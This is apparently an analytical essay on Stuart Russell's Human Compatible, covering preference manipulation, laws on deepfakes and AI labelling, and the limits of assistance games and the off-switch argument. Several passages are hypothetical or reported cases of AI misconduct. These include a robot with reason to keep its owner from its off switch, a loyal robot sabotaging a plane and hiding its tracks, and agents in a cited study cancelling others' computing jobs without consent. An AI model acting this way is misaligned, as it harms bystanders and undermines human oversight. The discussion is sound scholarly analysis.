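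But they acknowledge that the simplest assistance games don't deal with technology that changes the user's preferences. The reason lies in the definition. The parameter $\theta$, which describes what the human wants, takes its value at the start and never changes. If the robot's actions can alter it, the designer has to choose between at least two objectives:

$$\sum_t \gamma^t R(s_t,a^H_t,a^R_t;\theta_0) \quad\text{or}\quad \sum_t \gamma^t R(s_t,a^H_t,a^R_t;\theta_t).$$

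The first judges everything by what Harriet wanted at the start, and the second judges each moment by what she wants then.

Suppose Robbie chooses Harriet's entertainment for ten evenings, with no discounting. She values an evening of music at 6 and an evening of angry political videos at 4. After two evenings of videos, she would value each further evening of them at 10.

| Robbie's choice | Value by her original preferences | Value by her preferences at the time |
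|---|---|---|
| Music every evening | 60 | 60 |
| Videos every evening | 40 | 88 |

If Robbie counts Harriet's preferences at the time, he will choose the videos. He will then be behaving like the feed on page 8, although he knows exactly what she wants and has never deceived her. If he counts only her original preferences, he will choose music, but he will also keep her from a novel that would bore her for two evenings and delight her for the rest of her life. Russell says on page 241 that machines should serve people's current preferences, but this doesn't settle how Robbie should count preferences that he would cause.

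In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024), Carroll, Russell and colleagues compared eight ways of defining what a machine should aim for when it can influence people's preferences. Each either allowed influence that people would find undesirable or made the machine too cautious to be useful.

Meta-preferences could help Robbie decide. If he knew that Harriet objects to becoming angrier but welcomes difficult books, he could avoid the videos and suggest the novel. But he would have to learn this from her behavior, and people's behavior rarely reveals which influences they would accept. Harriet and her neighbor may also disagree about whether a church, a university or a political movement changes people in an acceptable way. Meta-preferences can change too. A cult may first teach its members to distrust outsiders and welcome its guidance. A machine that then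 consulted their meta-preferences would find that they approved of everything the cult did next.

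## The right to mental security and the laws that followed

On page 107 of *Human Compatible*, Russell responds to the problem of manipulated information by proposing a new human right to mental security, meaning a right to live in a largely true information environment. Governments have since passed much narrower laws, mostly on fake recordings, machines that don't disclose that they are machines, and particular uses of AI.

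### Article 3 and Article 19

Russell models the right to mental security on the right to physical security. Article 3 of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights (1948) gives everyone a right to "life, liberty and security of person", and most people can now live day to day without fearing injury or death. Russell thinks minds need similar protection because people tend to believe what they see and hear. Even people who expect politicians to lie have trouble believing how brazenly some of them do it.

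The Universal Declaration of Human Rights contains no right to mental security. Article 18 protects freedom of thought, and Article 19 protects freedom of expression, including the right to "impart information and ideas through any media and regardless of frontiers", without requiring the information to be true. Russell concludes that anyone in the world has a right to impart false information to anyone else. This is slightly too strong, since Article 29 allows laws that protect the rights of others, and most countries punish fraud and defamation. But few countries punish lies about public affairs that defame nobody.

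Russell considers democracies' fear of government control over speech justified, but he criticizes them for relying on a "naïve trust" that truth will win in the end instead of considering whether anyone can think freely without access to true information. Some evidence supports him. Soroush Vosoughi, Deb Roy and Sinan Aral (2018) followed about 126,000 stories on Twitter and found that users were 70% more likely to repost false ones than true ones. But the sample contained only stories that fact-checkers had investigated, so it doesn't show how ordinary news spreads.

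The exception Russell mentions is Germany's Network Enforcement Act of 2017. It required large platforms to remove obviously illegal posts within 24 hours of a complaint and most other illegal posts within a week, or risk fines of up to 50 million euros. Russell writes that the act covered hate speech and fake news, but it covered only posts that broke existing criminal laws, such as those against incitement and defamation, so a false claim that broke no criminal law could stay up. The Federal Office of Justice fined Facebook two million euros in 2019 for reporting complaints incompletely. In 2022 it fined Telegram a total of 5.125 million euros for lacking a proper complaints channel and an authorized recipient in Germany. Germany repealed most of the act in 2024, when the European Union's Digital Services Act replaced it.

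### Known facts and licensed fact-checkers

Russell's remedies start from a weakness in reputation systems. People trust a source because other trusted sources vouch for it, so enough false information can corrupt the whole system. One way to protect the system is to add facts that are certainly true. If a land registry shows that Harriet owns a house, it doesn't matter how many websites list her neighbor as the owner.

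In many countries, notaries supply such facts for contracts and property. Russell notes that a London company of scriveners has done this work since 1373, and suggests that fact-checkers could adopt formal standards, professional qualifications and licenses. However, fact-checking often requires more judgment than a notary needs to confirm who signed a document. Two honest fact-checkers may disagree about whether a politician's claim about crime is misleading.

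Technology companies have developed a standard called C2PA that works somewhat like a notary for pictures. A camera or editing program attaches a cryptographically signed record of the file's origin and edits. A staged scene can still carry a valid signature. Many websites also strip out the data, so a missing signature proves little.

The closest thing fact-checkers have to a license is certification by the International Fact-Checking Network, which reviews members' methods and funding. From 2016, Meta used certified organizations to check posts on Facebook, and showed posts they rated false to fewer people. In January 2025 Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, announced the end of the program in the United States, saying the checkers had been too politically biased. That month, Google told the European Commission it would not add fact-checks to its search results or YouTube videos.

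The evidence on fact-checks gave little reason to abandon them. Cameron Martel and David Rand (2024) found that warning labels from fact-checkers reduced belief in false headlines by about 28%, and by 13% even among people who trusted fact-checkers least. Zuckerberg's complaint that fact-checkers are biased is a separate matter, and they do have to choose which claims to examine.

Meta replaced the program with a system modeled on X's Community Notes, in which users write corrections and other users rate them. The software estimates the rating that reader $u$ will give note $n$ as

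$$\hat r_{un}=\mu+i_u+i_n+f_u f_n,$$

where $\mu$ is the average rating, $i_u$ is how generous the reader is and $f_u f_n$ is how well the note fits the reader's side. The remaining term, $i_n$, is the note's appeal to everyone, and the software publishes notes for which it is high.

Suppose 90 raters are on the left ($f_u=-1$) and 10 on the right ($f_u=1$), and ignore the first two terms. All the left-wing raters and none of the right-wing ones find note A helpful, so its average is 0.9. Note B averages 0.8 on both sides. The equation fits A's ratings with $i_n=0.5$ and $f_n=-0.5$, and B's with $i_n=0.8$ and $f_n=0$, so the software ranks B higher, though a simple vote would put A first.

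This partly solves Russell's problem of circular trust, since one group can't get a note published just by vouching for its own members. But people can agree on something false, and on the most divisive subjects they may never agree. Most proposed notes never appear, but the published ones help. Isaac Slaughter and colleagues (2025) estimated that a published note cut further reposts by about 46%, although many people had already seen the post by then.

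### Making lies expensive

Russell's second way to protect reputation systems is to make it cost money to post false information. Some hotel sites accept reviews only from people who booked and paid through the site, and he writes that ratings on these sites are much less biased. Dina Mayzlin, Yaniv Dover and Judith Chevalier (2014) compared the same hotels on Expedia, which required a booking, and TripAdvisor, which didn't. Hotels with more to gain from faking reviews had relatively more top ratings on TripAdvisor, and their neighbors had relatively more bad ones.

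A fake review pays if its value $v$ is greater than its cost $c$ plus the expected penalty, which is the chance $q$ of punishment times the fine $F$:

$$v>c+qF.$$

Suppose a fake review is worth 30 dollars to a hotelier. Posting one about a rival requires booking a 100-dollar room there, so the hotelier loses 70 dollars. Praising their own hotel requires only booking one of its empty rooms and paying the site's 15-dollar commission, so the hotelier gains 15 dollars. A one-in-a-thousand chance of a 50,000-dollar fine would add an average of 50 dollars to the cost of each fake, making self-praise unprofitable too.

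The United States now has a fine of about that size for fake reviews. A Federal Trade Commission rule has banned buying and selling them since October 2024, including reviews attributed to people who don't exist, which covers many that AI generates. Of the remedies Russell lists, this one has become law most completely. It is much harder to apply to politics, where the author of a false post may be anonymous and abroad.

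A small fee may even make things worse. In November 2022 someone paid Twitter eight dollars for a verification badge, posed as the drug company Eli Lilly and announced that insulin was free. The badge made the lie more convincing, and the fee was trivial compared with the effect.

Russell also expects reputation to make media organizations honest. He argues that almost nobody would knowingly choose to be lied to and no news outlet wants to be known as a liar, so outlets have an incentive to adopt codes of conduct. Platforms could then offer users a feed containing only sources that follow a code and accept outside checks. Fox News's conduct after the 2020 election is strong evidence against relying on reputation. The channel broadcast false claims that Dominion's voting machines had changed votes. Internal messages showed that some hosts didn't believe the claims, while colleagues worried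 about losing viewers to channels that repeated them. In 2023 Fox paid Dominion 787.5 million dollars to settle a suit under long-established defamation law, which applied only because the claims had injured a company that could sue.

The European Union has a code of practice on disinformation for platforms, which became part of its enforcement of the Digital Services Act in July 2025. Companies still choose whether to sign, and X left in 2023.

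### Fabricated recordings of real people

Russell is more willing to punish people who fabricate recordings. Many countries and American states forbid recording a phone call without permission, so he thinks it should at least be possible to penalize people for creating fictitious audio and video of real people.

Legislators have moved fastest on sexual deepfakes. The Take It Down Act, which President Trump signed in May 2025, makes it a federal crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including images made with AI. Since May 2026 platforms have had to remove them within 48 hours of a valid request. Britain has made it an offense even to create a sexual deepfake of an adult without consent.

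The European Union's AI Act now also bans the AI systems that produce realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their explicit consent, and those that produce child sexual abuse material. The ban took effect on 2 December 2026, with fines of up to 35 million euros or 7% of worldwide turnover, according to Jarovsky (2026), in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*. It applies to a general image generator if users can foreseeably and repeatedly get such pictures from it and the company hasn't taken reasonable precautions. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) lists possible precautions, such as cleaning the training data, training the system to refuse and filtering its output. It excludes cartoonish images and pictures that don't show an identifiable person.

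These laws protect consent more than truth. A sexual deepfake humiliates its victim even if a caption labels it fake, whereas an accurate caption on the video of Senator X would remove most of the deception. A government can therefore ban sexual deepfakes without accepting Russell's proposed right to mental security.

American courts have made political deepfakes harder to ban. In 2019, a month before Russell's book came out, Texas outlawed deceptive videos intended to influence an election, and more than twenty states have since passed their own rules. But in August 2025 a federal judge struck down two California laws after a challenge by Christopher Kohls, who had made a parody advertisement with an imitation of Kamala Harris's voice. The judge ruled that one law violated the constitutional protection of speech and that the other conflicted with a federal law that shields platforms from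 liability for users' posts.

Denmark is trying to protect everyone's face and voice from deepfakes, whatever their subject. The culture minister, Zenia Stampe, introduced a bill on 8 October 2026 to ban sharing realistic digital imitations of people without their consent, B.T.'s *Kulturminister vil forbyde at dele AI-kopier af personer* (2026) reported. Someone had turned one of Stampe's photographs into a video in which she appeared to speak. She hoped the law would take effect at the new year. Earlier drafts had set start dates in March and July 2026.

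The bill is less punitive than Russell wanted. Under the political agreement behind it, people who share a deepfake face neither fines nor prison, according to Stoneslaw's *Denmark political parties agree to protect Danes against deepfakes*. The person imitated can demand its removal, and the authorities can fine a platform that refuses. Russell had criticized Germany's law for the same approach, penalizing the platform but not the person who posted the falsehood. The Danish culture ministry, Kulturministeriet, acknowledged that the rules apply only in Denmark, so a video removed there may still be visible in other countries.

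Denmark would put the new protection in its copyright law, but the legal scholar Bernt Hugenholtz objected that this was the wrong place for it. A question to the minister in Folketinget's *Kulturudvalget (KUU) Alm. del* (2025), the Danish parliament's culture committee papers, explains that copyright normally helps people share creative work through licenses and payment, while the bill is supposed to stop sharing.

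### Labels for machines and their output

Labeling a fake lets people know what it is without removing it from circulation. On page 251 Russell mentions a then-new California law that forbids machines from impersonating humans in certain circumstances. It applies to bots that hide what they are in order to sell something or influence a vote. California now also requires companion chatbots to remind children every three hours that they are talking to a machine and should take a break.

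Article 50 of the EU's AI Act is much broader. Since 2 August 2026, companies have had to tell people when they are dealing with an AI system, unless it is obvious. Anyone who uses AI professionally to make a deepfake must disclose it, with lighter rules for art and satire. Companies must also mark synthetic audio, images, video and text so that software can detect them. According to the European Audiovisual Observatory, systems already on the market had until 2 December to comply with the marking rule. China has required both visible and hidden labels since September 2025.

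The marking rule requires a method to be reliable only as far as technically feasible, and it exempts tools that merely help with standard editing. It will catch many careless users of commercial products, but a propagandist can run an openly available model on a private computer and leave out the mark. Labels could then make unlabeled fakes more convincing, if people assume that anything without a label is real. Gordon Pennycook and colleagues (2020) found a similar effect with fact-checks. When some false headlines carried warnings, people were more inclined to believe the false headlines without them.

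A label also shows how a picture was made, not whether it misleads. An AI-generated diagram of a heart can be accurate, and an old photograph of a riot with the wrong date can mislead millions of people without any use of AI.

### Article 5 of the AI Act

In chapter 10, Russell predicts rules against designs that "consistently manipulate preferences or produce addictive behavior" (p. 252). The closest general law is Article 5 of the AI Act. Its original eight bans have applied since 2 February 2025, and the Commission and national authorities began enforcement on 2 August 2026, according to EUbusiness' *EU starts to enforce AI Act rules and transparency requirements* (2026).

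The German regulator Bundesnetzagentur explains in *Prohibited practices* that the ban on manipulation applies only to systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. These must also materially distort people's behavior, or aim to, and cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to. The regulator's examples include chatbots that encourage self-harm. A separate ban covers systems that exploit people's age, disability or poverty.

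The act would probably not cover the feed Russell describes. A company that trained its software to get clicks could say that it never used a manipulative technique on purpose, and a regulator would have to show that becoming more partisan is a significant harm. A chatbot that wins votes with false claims is deceptive, but a regulator would still have to show significant harm. The act's test concerns decisions and harm, whereas Russell was worried about changes in what people want.

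Other laws come closer to his prediction about addiction. New York and California restricted addictive feeds for children in 2024. In February 2026, the European Commission preliminarily found that TikTok's endless scrolling, autoplay and personalized recommendations broke the Digital Services Act.

Article 5 deals more directly with Russell's official, who wants to reward and punish citizens for their general behavior. It bans governments and companies from scoring people on their social behavior or personal characteristics if the score leads to bad treatment in an unrelated part of life, or to treatment that is unjustified or disproportionate. A city could not charge Harriet more for train tickets because she hadn't visited a sick friend, but a bank may still refuse her a loan because she failed to repay the last one.

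The rules on surveillance have more exceptions. The act bans building facial recognition databases by indiscriminately collecting pictures from the internet or security cameras, and using biometric data to infer individuals' political opinions, religion or sexual orientation. It also bans police from identifying people in public places by live facial recognition and similar methods, except for purposes listed in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026):

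- searching for missing people and for victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation
- preventing a specific and imminent threat to life, or a terrorist attack
- finding suspects in listed crimes that carry a maximum sentence of at least four years

A judge or independent authority must approve each use. In an emergency, the police can start without approval if they apply for it within 24 hours, but they must stop and delete everything if the request is refused.

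The ban on live identification doesn't cover searches of recorded footage, which the act only regulates. This distinction mattered within weeks, when Hungary's parliament in March 2025 allowed police to use facial recognition against people who attended a banned Pride march. Critics argued that this broke Article 5 because attending was a minor offense, but that depended partly on whether the police compared faces live or afterward. Huge crowds marched in June, and the police later said they would not penalize the participants.

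The AI Act leaves a larger gap by exempting systems used only for national security. The ministry in Russell's chapter was a state security service, so a modern version of it could claim the exemption. Each member state also decides whether regulators can fine its public authorities.

Enforcement of Article 5 has barely begun. In the best-known case, X's chatbot Grok produced sexualized images of real people, and the Commission, two British regulators and the Irish data protection authority opened formal investigations, according to Paul Weiss' *Next stop on the digital omnibus*. Those investigations rest on older laws about platforms and personal data.

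### Who decides what is true

On page 109, Russell raises the main objection to the right he proposes when he writes that "no one wants a Ministry of Truth", the propaganda office in George Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four*. A right to true information seems to require someone with the power to say what is true. The US Supreme Court also referred to the Ministry of Truth in *United States v. Alvarez* (2012), when it struck down a law against falsely claiming military honors. Nobody disputed that Xavier Alvarez had lied about winning the Medal of Honor.

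The main opinion in *Alvarez* recommended something very like Russell's first remedy. The government could publish a database of medal winners, so that anyone could expose a false claim without a prosecution. Congress later passed a narrower law against lying about medals to obtain money or another benefit. Both protect people from deception without giving officials a general power over false speech.

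Singapore gave its ministers such a power under a law that took effect in October 2019, the month Russell's book was published. Any minister can order the correction or removal of a false statement of fact if the minister considers it to be in the public interest. People can appeal to a court, and a correction order leaves the original post up with a link to the government's version. But some of the first orders went to opposition politicians, and a government with this power is often judging claims about itself.

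Judges of truth can also make honest mistakes. In February 2021 Facebook began removing claims that the COVID-19 virus was man-made, and in May it stopped, because scientists and governments were again treating a laboratory origin as possible. John Stuart Mill's case for free speech in *On Liberty* (1859) rests on this kind of error, because a censor can't correct mistakes that nobody may dispute. Mill didn't share the trust in truth that Russell attributes to democracies, and he calls the idea that truth always defeats persecution a "pleasant falsehood".

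The Danish bill raises a smaller version of the problem. It allows satire, parody and political criticism unless they amount to misinformation that seriously endangers others, according to Euronews' *Denmark introduces bill to protect people's faces and voices from deepfakes* (2026). The think tank Justitia objected that Danish law doesn't clearly define misinformation, and a member of parliament raised this objection with the minister in a question recorded by Folketinget. Stampe has admitted that the line will be difficult to draw and wants the courts to draw it.

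Russell's right is easier to defend if it requires governments to support reliable information than if it lets them remove falsehoods. Public records, secure signatures and independent fact-checkers make the truth easier to find, and people remain free to dispute them. But under this version, someone who has been deceived has nobody to sue, so the right is much weaker than the one in Article 3.

### Freedom of thought and cognitive liberty

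Lawyers who want to protect people from manipulation can already invoke Article 18, which protects freedom of thought. The treaty that turned much of the Declaration into binding law lets governments limit the expression of beliefs but not freedom of thought itself. In a 2021 report, the UN expert Ahmed Shaheed wrote that this freedom includes protection against having to reveal one's thoughts, being punished for them or having them impermissibly altered. It is hard to say which alterations are impermissible, because arguments and advertisements are also meant to change people's minds.

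Freedom of thought protects people from certain methods of influence, whereas mental security concerns the accuracy of the information they receive. An app that detects when Harriet is lonely and then shows her a truthful gambling advertisement may interfere with her freedom of thought. A newspaper that mistakenly reports the wrong election result makes her information less accurate without manipulating her. Russell's argument requires both protections, because the feed he describes could change people's preferences using only true stories.

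In *The Battle for Your Brain* (2023), the legal scholar Nita Farahany defends cognitive liberty, a right to self-determination over one's brain and mental experiences. It includes both privacy from devices that read brain activity and the freedom to alter one's own mind. This right has made more legal progress than Russell's right to mental security, mainly on brain data. Chile amended its constitution in 2021 to protect brain activity, and in 2023 its Supreme Court ordered the American company Emotiv to delete data that a headset had collected from a former senator.

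Cognitive liberty and the right to mental security conflict when people choose falsehood. Someone may prefer a channel that flatters their side, or want an AI companion to insist that it loves them. Cognitive liberty gives them a strong claim to be left alone, and they could also waive their own right to mental security, as a person can give up privacy. But their choice affects others once they vote or repeat what they have heard, and no one can have a largely true information environment alone.

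## Why an assistance game does not stop a bad owner

In an assistance game, the machine works for the person whose preferences it is learning. The mathematics shows that this person will be better off, but it doesn't guarantee any protection for people they want to cheat or hurt. So although Russell hopes to prove the design beneficial, it doesn't ensure that a machine will refuse to take part in misuse. Such refusals would add a safeguard to the laws passed since 2019, most of which try to prevent misuse by restricting people and companies. Russell discusses this problem in chapter 9 of *Human Compatible*, but none of the solutions he considers there is complete.

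### The off switch and the bystander

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) argues that a robot unsure about a plan should wait and let the human decide, and proves this for a human who decides rationally. In the example from *Human Compatible*, Robbie is considering booking Harriet into an expensive hotel. Booking at once is worth 10 to her on average, and waiting is worth 18.

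A simpler set of numbers shows who benefits. Suppose Robbie has a plan that is worth +40 to Harriet with probability 0.6 and −60 with probability 0.4. Going ahead at once is worth

$$0.6\times 40-0.4\times 60=0,$$

the same as switching himself off. If he waits, Harriet will approve the plan when it is good for her and switch him off when it isn't, so waiting is worth $0.6\times 40=24$.

Now add a bystander who loses 100 whenever Robbie carries out the plan.

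| Robbie's choice | Harriet | Bystander | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go ahead at once | 0 | −100 | −100 |
| Switch himself off | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Wait for Harriet | 24 | −60 | −36 |

If Robbie counts only Harriet's utility, he waits, in line with the theorem, and six times out of ten she tells him to go ahead. The two people's combined expected utility is then $0.6\times(40-100)=-36$, so it would be higher if he switched himself off. The theorem is still correct, because it concerns only Harriet's utility. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues left the effect of adding a second human to future work.

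The theorem depends on Harriet's judgment but not on her character. If she makes the wrong decision with probability $e$, waiting is worth

$$24(1-e)-24e=24(1-2e),$$

so Robbie should defer to her as long as she does better than a coin toss. The paper's example of someone who should not have an off switch is a toddler riding alone in a self-driving car. A ruthless adult who always knows what is good for her gets as much deference as the model allows.

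More recent proofs have the same limitation. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) covers only one human and one robot, which learns her utility from the choices she reports. If she is rational, the robot always stays under her supervision. If her rationality is limited, it does so only if it keeps track of its uncertainty about what she wants. The paper also finds that she has no incentive to lie to the robot.

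Russell's first principle is about human preferences in general, not one owner's, but people easily confuse the two. In 80,000 Hours' *The flaws that make today's AI architecture unsafe*, the host reads out the principle correctly when introducing an interview with Russell, but a few sentences later he describes a machine that wants to achieve its owner's goal.

Robbie could give the bystander's interests as much weight as Harriet's. He would then switch himself off without asking her, and the bystander would be safe. But this weakens the argument for the off switch. Suppose another plan would leave Harriet worse off by 10 and a stranger better off by 100. A selfish Harriet will switch Robbie off, so waiting for her decision has a total value of 0, while going ahead has a total value of 90. Robbie now has a reason to keep her away from the switch. The original proof works because Harriet's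 decision is always right by Robbie's standard, and this stops being true once he counts people she doesn't care about.

So protecting others from Harriet means taking some control away from her. A court or regulator could hold the switch instead, and might weigh everyone's interests better than she would, but a household robot can't consult either one before every errand.

### Loyal AI and the delayed plane

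Russell starts with the simplest way for a machine to deal with other people, which is to ignore them. He uses the term "loyal AI" for a machine that considers only its owner's preferences, and shows the problem with it in a scene on page 215. Harriet has forgotten her twentieth-anniversary dinner at seven and is due to meet the secretary-general at seven thirty. Robbie tells her not to worry, because he has arranged a computer malfunction that will delay the secretary-general's plane.

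If Harriet cares about other people, Robbie will know that she would hate his plan to delay planes, so he will never try it. If she doesn't, he has no reason not to delay them, and he could also steal from online bank accounts for her.

Under strict liability, Harriet would have to pay for any harm Robbie does, whether or not she was careless, as owners of dogs that bite do in many American states. This obvious remedy would make Robbie want to keep her out of trouble, but Russell replies that he could do so by making sure nobody finds out about the harm.

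Suppose the delay is worth 10 to Harriet and costs the passengers 1,000, which she must pay if investigators trace it to Robbie. If they succeed half the time, the plan is worth

$$10-0.5\times 1{,}000=-490,$$

and Robbie drops it. But suppose he can spend 2 on covering his tracks, which cuts the chance of discovery to one in a thousand. The plan is then worth $10-2-1=7$. A court could restore the deterrent by raising the penalty above 8,000, until Robbie found a better way to hide.

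This is an example of what Russell calls the loophole principle (p. 203). If a sufficiently intelligent machine has an incentive to bring something about, people generally cannot write prohibitions that stop it from doing that or something equivalent. He compares this with tax law, which governments have tried to write without loopholes for thousands of years.

Russell is too dismissive of strict liability, though. Some harms are hard to hide, such as a delivery robot knocking someone down in the street. Russell mentions that the law could hold Robbie's manufacturer liable instead of Harriet, but he doesn't discuss how different the effects could be. A manufacturer that has to pay for the damage has a reason to build robots whose objectives include avoiding it. The loophole principle applies to restraining a machine that already has a bad incentive, whereas a manufacturer can change that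 incentive. The manufacturer might still prefer robots that hide the damage, but it would have to keep that design secret from its engineers, its customers and the courts.

Even if the law prevented every crime, a loyal robot with an indifferent owner would be unpleasant to live with. Harriet's robot, Robbie, would cut in line at the supermarket whenever he could. If he saw a passerby have a heart attack while he was walking home, he would keep going so that Harriet's ice cream didn't melt. Russell expects that societies would have to pass hundreds of new laws a day to close the loopholes robots found. People mostly don't exploit loopholes, because they understand the moral principles behind the law or aren't clever enough to find the loopholes.

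*Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) gives some idea of what happens when everyone has their own machine. It tested AI agents on 77 tasks in which several people needed the same limited resource. In one group of tasks, researchers wanted to run more jobs overnight than their shared computing budget allowed. A single Claude Opus 5 agent serving all of them achieved 64% of the best possible result. When each researcher had a separate agent and the agents could message each other, they achieved 30%. Agents running on OpenAI's and Alibaba's models cancelled or cut back other people's jobs without consent about four to seven times per run on average, but Opus 5 never did.

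These users had harmless aims, and ruthlessness doesn't explain most of the loss. Many agents in large groups did nothing, and runs in which agents interfered with each other's jobs usually scored higher than runs of the same task without interference. The experiment supports Russell's view that a machine serving everyone can do better than many machines serving one person each, but it is weaker evidence that loyal machines will behave like the Robbie in the supermarket.

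Russell's worst case is a Harriet who enjoys other people's suffering. A loyal Robbie would look for ways to hurt people that were legal or impossible to detect. He would also have to report back to her, since she couldn't enjoy the harm without knowing about it.

### What a machine learns from a villain

Russell argues on page 179 that a machine can study people's motives without adopting them, just as criminologists don't become criminals. He is answering the common objection that a machine that learns from human behavior will pick up human vices. His example is an official who takes bribes for building permits because his salary is too low to send his children to university. A machine that watches him will learn that he badly wants his children to have an education, rather than learning to take bribes, and it will look for ways to help him that don't make anyone else worse off.

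This is a good answer to the worry about imitation, and it follows from the design, since the machine has no preferences of its own to corrupt. But the machine in the example already considers other people. If Robbie were loyal only to the official, and bribes were the easiest way to pay the university fees, Robbie would help him collect the bribes.

The example also works because the official's aim is innocent, so Robbie can replace the bribes with something better, such as a scholarship. He can't do this for an owner who wants to make a neighbor suffer, because any plan that spares the neighbor fails to give the owner what she wants. Russell accepts this, and writes that machines may need to treat people differently if they actively prefer that others suffer. Doing so requires a rule about whose preferences to count, which a machine can't get just by learning more about its owner.

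### Counting everyone

Russell's main alternative to loyal AI is a utilitarian machine, which weighs everyone's preferences equally and maximizes the sum. He draws on the economist John Harsanyi, who proved in 1955 that, under fairly weak assumptions, anyone acting for a group must maximize a weighted sum of its members' utilities. Harsanyi argued that an impartial agent should make the weights equal.

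People's preferences include preferences about other people. Russell represents these with a caring factor, a number saying how much one person's utility rises or falls with another's well-being. Let $w_A$ and $w_B$ be Alice's and Bob's own well-being, leaving aside what they feel about each other. Their utilities are

$$U_A=w_A+C_{AB}w_B,\qquad U_B=w_B+C_{BA}w_A.$$

If $C_{AB}$ is positive, Alice is glad when Bob does well. If it is zero, she is selfish. If it is negative, she gains from his losses, which Russell calls negative altruism. Robbie maximizes

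$$U_A+U_B=(1+C_{BA})\,w_A+(1+C_{AB})\,w_B.$$

Treating Alice and Bob equally protects Bob for most values of Alice's caring factor. If she is selfish, she can't get Robbie to ruin Bob for a small gain of her own, because Robbie counts Bob's loss in full. But if her caring factor is −2, the weight on Bob's well-being is $1-2=-1$. Each unit of well-being that Robbie takes from Bob lowers Bob's utility by 1 and raises Alice's by 2, so a machine that treats them equally will hurt Bob for her enjoyment.

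Nobody has to hate Bob that much. If ten people each have a caring factor of −0.2 toward him, the weight is

$$1+10\times(-0.2)=-1,$$

and Robbie hurts him just as he would for Alice. In a country where a million people dislike Bob, an average factor of −0.000002 is enough. Affection from friends and family counts in his favor, so a plain sum is most dangerous to people whom many others dislike and few know well. Members of a persecuted minority are often in that position.

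Maximizing the sum of everyone's utilities can also be unfair to kind people, even when nobody is malicious. Suppose Robbie divides 100 units of goods between Alice and Bob, and each person's well-being is the square root of their share. If both are selfish, he gives them 50 each. If Alice is selfish and Bob has a caring factor of 0.5 toward her, Robbie gives her about 69 and Bob about 31, because the sum counts her well-being once for her and again, at half weight, for Bob.

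Russell notices this problem on page 229 but thinks that Bob would be at peace with the result and would even resist a transfer from Alice to himself. He is wrong in most cases. If both have a share, then under Robbie's division, moving a little from Alice to Bob would leave the sum of their utilities unchanged. A selfish Alice would lose from that move, so Bob must gain from it. In the example, Bob's utility is 9.7 with Robbie's division and 10.6 with an equal one. Russell's claim can hold if Bob cares about Alice so much that Robbie gives her everything. Russell defends it with the case of a newborn daughter, for whom a parent might want this.

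So Bob would do better by hiding his kindness, and Alice by faking a grudge. If she convinced Robbie that her caring factor was −0.5, he would give her 90 units and Bob 10.

### Ignoring malice

Harsanyi proposed leaving sadism, envy, resentment and malice out of the sum, arguing that goodwill toward one person can't oblige anybody to help that person hurt someone else. Russell agrees that designers could reasonably put "a (cautious) thumb on the scales of justice" here. In the notation above, Robbie treats every negative caring factor as zero, so the weight on Bob's well-being never falls below 1. The ten people's dislike of Bob no longer affects what happens to him, and Alice gains nothing by faking a grudge.

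This removes the reward for cruelty, but a majority can still benefit at Bob's expense. If a thousand people would each gain 0.2 from a park where his house stands, and he would lose 100 by moving, the sum still favors the park, even if none of them wishes him harm. Russell argues that a sensible utilitarian would respect individual rights, because a policy of sacrificing people whenever the sum favored it would make everyone's life insecure. Robbie would then have to consider that insecurity as well as the people directly affected.

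Malice is also hard to recognize. Russell thinks negative altruism comes less from sadism than from envy and pride, which are very common. The economist Jeffrey Sachs once told him about a farmer in Bangladesh who had lost his house, fields, animals and one of his children in a flood. When Sachs offered sympathy, the farmer said he was pretty happy, because his neighbor had lost his wife and all his children too.

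An equation in the book's notes shows how envy and pride get mixed up with ordinary caring. If Alice has an envy coefficient $E$ and a pride coefficient $P$, both of which apply to the difference between her well-being and Bob's, her utility is

$$U_A=(1+E+P)\,w_A+(C_{AB}-E-P)\,w_B.$$

Suppose Alice cares about Bob a lot, with $C_{AB}=0.8$, but her envy and pride add up to 0.5. Her utility is $1.5w_A+0.3w_B$. Carol feels no envy or pride and has a caring factor of only 0.2, so her utility is $w_C+0.2w_B$. The two women would make the same trade-offs between their own well-being and Bob's, because both count his one-fifth as much as their own. But if Robbie is supposed to ignore envy and pride, he should use 0.8 for Alice and 0.2 for Carol. He can't learn these values from their trade-offs, so he would need other evidence, such as how Alice talks about Bob when Bob isn't there.

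Russell also worries about what else would be lost if Robbie ignored pride, since pride may be essential to self-respect. Some wishes to harm people also have a decent purpose. For example, a robbery victim who wants the robber imprisoned may want revenge, protection for others, or both. Russell suggests weighing the benefits of deterrence and prevention against the harm to the offender.

A bad owner can also disguise malice. If Harriet knows that Robbie ignores her wish to see her neighbor suffer, she can say that she needs his land for a garden. Robbie would then weigh her pretended love of gardening against the neighbor's loss of his home. He may still refuse because that loss is large. But when the harm and the claimed benefit are closer in size, ignoring malice depends on Robbie knowing Harriet's motives, and the rule gives her a reason to hide them.

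In his essay of 2022, Russell still listed the preferences of "evil individuals" among the open research problems.

### The Somalia problem

Even if Robbie could solve all these problems and weigh everyone's interests fairly, he would run into what Russell calls the Somalia problem. On page 226, Harriet comes home hungry after a long day and asks Robbie for dinner. He tells her that people in Somalia need help more urgently and that he is leaving. She may be proud of him, but she has paid a lot of money for a robot that leaves when she needs it. Nobody would buy such a robot, so nobody would build one, and it would do no good for anyone.

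Russell suggests that Robbie could have some loyalty to Harriet, perhaps related to what she paid for him, and that society could compensate her if it wanted his help with other things. He also suggests that robots could coordinate so that they didn't all go to Somalia at once, in which case Robbie might not have to go.

Partial loyalty is the most practical of these ideas, but a single number can't do everything it needs to do. Let Robbie give Harriet's well-being a weight of 1 and every stranger's a weight of $\lambda$. If dinner is worth 1 to her and his help is worth 1,000 to someone who is starving, he will stay home only if

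$$1>1{,}000\,\lambda,\quad\text{so}\quad \lambda<0.001.$$

But the bystander in the off-switch example loses 100 from a plan that may bring Harriet 40. Robbie will refuse to carry it out only if

$$100\,\lambda>40,\quad\text{so}\quad \lambda>0.4.$$

A Robbie who is selfish enough on Harriet's behalf to cook her dinner will treat the bystander's loss of 100 as less than 0.1.

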